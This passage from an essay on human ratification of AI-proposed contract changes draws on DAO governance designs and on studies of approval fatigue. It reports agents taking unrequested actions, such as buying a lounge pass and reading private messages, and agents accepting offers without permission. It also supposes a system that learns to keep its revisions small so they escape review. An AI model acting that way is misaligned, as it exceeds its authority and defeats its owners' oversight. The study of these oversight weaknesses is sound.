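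A veto window has the same weakness if the people it protects have to watch for notices themselves. Easy Track, a procedure for routine decisions at the staking service Lido, passes a motion unless holders of 0.5% of its voting tokens object within 72 hours. That threshold is low, but few people follow such votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured participation in 50 organizations run by token holders. In the median organization, about 3.2% of registered delegates voted on recent proposals, and their votes represented 4.3% of all tokens.

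One solution is to pay someone to watch for bad changes. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found 11 organizations that vote on a blockchain and give a designated authority the power to veto decisions. Such an authority is more likely to notice a bad change, but it can also block a good one. A small supplier could have its own AI agent read every notice and alert the owner to the few that matter.

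### Do people judge what they approve?

Laws on automated decisions have long relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Green and Chen tested this in 2019 by giving people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. People don't always defer, though. The same book describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back.

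A hiring experiment cited in *BiasLab* (2026) found that people deferred to a racially biased AI. Without AI, they selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI made recommendations, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time.

Recent evidence on AI agents comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the actions for which the coding agent asks permission. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, according to the blog Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

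Anthropic published its figures to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. But Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People may examine one large decision more carefully than each of a hundred small ones, which would favor yearly renewal over monthly approval. Plans also leave more room for honest disagreement than single commands do, which could explain part of the difference.

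Reviewers may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the agents received updates during the study, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to check this.

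Setting rules in advance might seem a way around this fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants worked under one of three systems:

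| System | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 60% | 18 |
| An AI reviewer allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 54% | 10 |
| The person sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 40% | 10.9 |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who still approved 46% of them.

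Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveler might want the lounge pass. Still, the experiment suggests that a person who can always decide later will put off setting a firm limit.

People seem to approve fewer flawed changes when they must explain their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%, and they accepted sound suggestions about as often as the others did. The comparison covered 129 students, and many of their written reasons were superficial. A manager who approves a contract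 revision could similarly be required to write one sentence on how it serves the contract's purpose, though none of these studies involved people reviewing contract terms.

### Forty-eight changes a day

A retailer's system proposes 1,000 revisions a day across its supplier contracts, and one manager reviews them. At ten minutes each, the manager can review 48 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all 1,000 at that pace would take 21 managers, while one manager working alone would have about 29 seconds for each.

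If 20 of each day's 1,000 revisions are bad and the manager picks 48 at random to review, she will see about one bad revision a day (48 × 20/1,000 = 0.96). If she recognizes bad revisions as rarely as the testers recognized dangerous commands, she will stop about one of the 160 that the system proposes every eight days. Contract managers may be better judges than those testers, but even a manager who recognized every bad revision she saw would stop only about one in 20.

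The manager therefore needs a rule for choosing which revisions to review. Reviewing the 48 largest would prevent the most expensive mistakes, but smaller ones would always pass, and a system that learns which proposals succeed might learn to keep its revisions small. She could instead use 36 reviews on the contracts that have changed most since signing and pick the other 12 at random, so that every revision has some chance of being reviewed.

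Partial checking leaves much of the harm in place even if the checkers never make mistakes. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated shoppers whose AI agents recommended products while a platform and its sellers learned to exploit those agents. When shoppers ignored the recommendation in 10% to 20% of cases, always picking the best product when they did, the harm fell by 9% to 20%. At 50%, it fell by 59%.

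Asking people to approve everything can backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files.

The box maker, by contrast, gets one notice a month and can probably spare ten minutes for it. Attention is scarce mainly at the retailer, so it makes little sense for its overworked manager to be the only person who approves a change.

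### Counting small changes together

Requiring approval only for changes above a threshold saves people's attention, but it lets small changes add up to a large one that nobody approved. If only price cuts above 5% need approval, the buyer's system can cut the price by 4.9% every month without it. A box that starts at $1 then costs 55 cents after a year (0.951¹² ≈ 0.55).

The parties can close the gap by measuring each proposal from the last price they both approved. The first cut, to 95.1 cents, still wouldn't need their approval. The second would, because it would take the price to 90.4 cents, 9.6% below the approved price of one dollar. Unlike a total cap, this rule allows the larger change if the parties approve it. Later proposals would then be measured from 90.4 cents, so the parties also need to see the total change since signing.

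*RiskControl Inbound Thresholds + Operational Fee USDT Conversion*, a proposal for the blockchain project Bifrost, would hold a transfer for about a day if it exceeded a single-transfer limit or pushed the total for the past 24 hours over a limit. A 24-hour total can catch someone who splits a large transfer into pieces and sends them on the same day. It would miss monthly price cuts, because no two of them fall within the same 24 hours.

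### Venus: small changes now, large ones after six hours

The lending service Venus uses a threshold together with a waiting period. Its risk adviser, Allez Labs, recommended the settings in *Risk Stewards*:

| Term | Largest change that takes effect at once | Minimum delay between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on deposits and loans | 50% of current value | 24 hours |
| Collateral factor (how much people can borrow against collateral) | 5% of current value | 48 hours |
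| Interest rate formula | None | 72 hours |

A revision goes through these steps:

1. Software publishes a recommended value, which expires after 48 hours.
2. A bot submits the value to Venus's contract, which checks that enough time has passed since the last change.
3. If the change is within the limit in the table, it takes effect immediately.
4. If the change is larger, it waits six hours. During that time, people whom Venus has authorized as executors can reject it.
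5. After six hours, an executor has to apply the change before the 48 hours run out. If no executor does so, it expires.

Changes to the interest rate formula always wait, because the contract can't measure how different one formula is from another.

Large changes fail if nobody acts, so the design requires approval above a threshold, and the six-hour wait is not a veto window. Venus adopted this design. *2026 Week 10 VIP* (2026), from March, describes the framework as already live and proposes that token holders adopt the settings in the table. An earlier version, described in Venus's documentation of *Risk Stewards*, covered only the caps and refused any change beyond the limit. The new design allows a large change if an executor agrees.

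The 5% threshold for collateral looks too high. Allez Labs warns that cutting a collateral factor by 2 percentage points in a large market can push heavily indebted borrowers into liquidation. If the factor is 80%, a 5% cut is 4 points, so the software could make twice that cut without any wait.

The design also doesn't track cumulative changes. Allez Labs calculates that a cap of 1 million could grow to about 3.4 million in three days of maximum increases, and expects people to notice and intervene. Relying on people may be enough for caps, because caps don't affect existing loans. But fifteen successive 5% cuts over 30 days would lower a collateral factor from 80% to 37%, and none of the cuts would have to wait.

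Borrowers have no part in the approval. When a forum member asked in *Proposed Risk Stewards Framework for More Efficient Risk Management* who controls the list of risk advisers, Venus replied that token holders must vote to add or remove one.

### Lido: delay the decision, then leave

Lido takes deposits of ether, stakes them on Ethereum and gives depositors a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, make the decisions, so one group can change terms that bind another. Lido's "dual governance", which LDO holders adopted in a near-unanimous vote according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*, gives depositors a way to resist. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* sets out the procedure:

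1. LDO holders approve a proposal. By default it waits three days, plus a day for technical reasons.
2. Depositors who object lock their stETH in a contract that LDO holders don't control. They keep earning staking rewards and can usually take the tokens back.
3. If they lock less than 1% of all stETH, the proposal goes ahead.
4. At 1%, the contract delays the proposal for at least 5 days. The delay grows with the opposition, up to 45 days. LDO holders can use the time to cancel or revise the proposal.
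5. If they persist and the opposition stays below 10%, the proposal can take effect after a final warning period of up to three days.
6. At 10%, a "rage quit" follows. All proposals stop until the objectors' tokens have left Lido. The objectors can no longer change their minds, and they have to wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether.

The delay varies because leaving takes time. Ethereum limits how quickly people can withdraw staked ether, so a fixed delay might end while depositors were still waiting to withdraw. *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the formal proposal, rejects fixed delays for this reason. The box maker has a similar problem if its contract gives it 30 days to leave but it needs six months to find another customer.

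An earlier design post, *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, describes the mechanism as a way for depositors to make a credible threat to leave and then negotiate. The threat works only if enough of them join. An unhappy depositor with 0.1% of the stETH can't delay anything alone, and depositors who hold their tokens through an exchange must move them before they can take part. If the proposal survives, depositors who stay can't keep the old terms.

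A committee can also switch the whole mechanism off in an emergency, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in the code. Lido set this power to expire on 20 June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI tools were finding more flaws in such systems, and included a commitment to reassess the need for it before then.

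### Why each party should ratify separately

A manager who approves an AI-negotiated deal for a company is protecting that company. If the deal cuts the price it pays for boxes by 2%, the manager has no reason to reject it. Only someone at the box maker is likely to object, so the buyer's approval isn't evidence that the cut is fair to both companies.

A single combined vote wouldn't solve this, because the larger or better organized side could outvote the other. Lido's design avoids this by counting depositors' objections separately from LDO holders' votes. An AI agent's acceptance is also a poor substitute for its owner's. In Liu's tests, some agents accepted offers without the required permission. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents hardly noticed their worse results. An owner could let the agent accept small changes but require the owner's approval for any change that takes the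 total of all changes past a set amount.

Separate approval gives each party the power to block a change, and either could abuse it. If paper doubles in price, the buyer can refuse to pay more for boxes and leave the box maker losing money on every order. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on changes that need no separate approval, such as those that follow a paper price index, and requiring approval for the rest.

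A right to refuse also gives little protection to a supplier that can't afford to lose the customer, because the supplier may approve a cut it knows is unfair.

### What a useful notice contains

A box maker that has already accepted several cuts might get this notice:

> We propose to pay 90 cents a box instead of 92 from 1 August, because the paper index fell by 2.2% in June. The price was $1.00 when you signed, so the total cut would be 10%. At 20,000 boxes a month, you would receive $2,000 a month less than at the start. If you refuse or do not reply by 20 July, the price stays at 92 cents and the contract continues.

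Showing the total change since signing keeps a series of small cuts from looking harmless. The insurance trials support showing an earlier price, though they compared only one year with the next. Nobody has tested whether a total since signing works better. The box maker can check the reason against the index, which it couldn't do if the notice cited only "market conditions". The notice's last line matters because a supplier that thinks refusal will end the contract may accept a cut it could safely refuse.

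Venus's proposed notices include the market, the term, its old and new values, and the reason for the change. They leave out the total change and the choices available to the borrower. A borrower would also need to know the effect on their own loan, such as "your health factor will fall from 1.04 to 0.99", because a change in a collateral factor means little to most people.

The notice should also stay separate from other changes. Tao and colleagues point out that AI writing tools often present a long list of suggestions with a single prompt to accept them all, which makes accepting everything easier than choosing among them. A buyer could likewise hide a later payment date among ten harmless wording corrections.

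### Does approval remove the speed that justified delegation?

If a person has to approve every revision, the software is no faster than that person, and a vote is slower still. According to Venus Protocol's documentation, changing a risk setting takes 24 hours of voting plus a six-hour delay. Chaos Labs and Gauntlet counted more than 65 adjustments they had proposed under Aave's early steward system that would otherwise have needed a full vote. During Aave's shortage in February 2026, utilization peaked 11 hours after passing the kink, so approval the next morning might have come too late.

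People can approve a rule in advance, let the software apply it immediately, and then approve only the changes that go beyond it. In most supply contracts, speed isn't the main benefit anyway. The box buyer proposes a price on 1 April for orders from 1 May, which leaves the box maker a month to answer. The software saves the buyer the work of preparing and negotiating thousands of small changes, even if the box maker spends ten minutes on each notice.

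Some changes can also take effect before they are approved. If a surcharge needs to change today, the system can apply the new one and give the other party 14 days to ratify it. If that party doesn't, the system restores the old surcharge and refunds the difference. This works for money that one side can pay back, but a borrower who has lost collateral in a liquidation may not get it back.

The waiting periods need protection too, since a party in a hurry could shorten one just before making a bad change. The lending service Morpho lets its vault managers set different waits for different actions, such as a week for risky ones and a day for routine ones. A manager who wants to shorten a wait must first wait out the current one.

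Some terms are both urgent and hard to reverse, such as the price at which a lender values collateral in a falling market. No person can check such a price in time, so the parties have to rely on limits and on testing the software before it goes live. But not every automated term is urgent. Aave's faulty update in March took effect within seconds, although the values it replaced were causing no problems. Waiting a day would have done almost no harm, and a reviewer could have caught the error by comparing the new ceiling with the market price.
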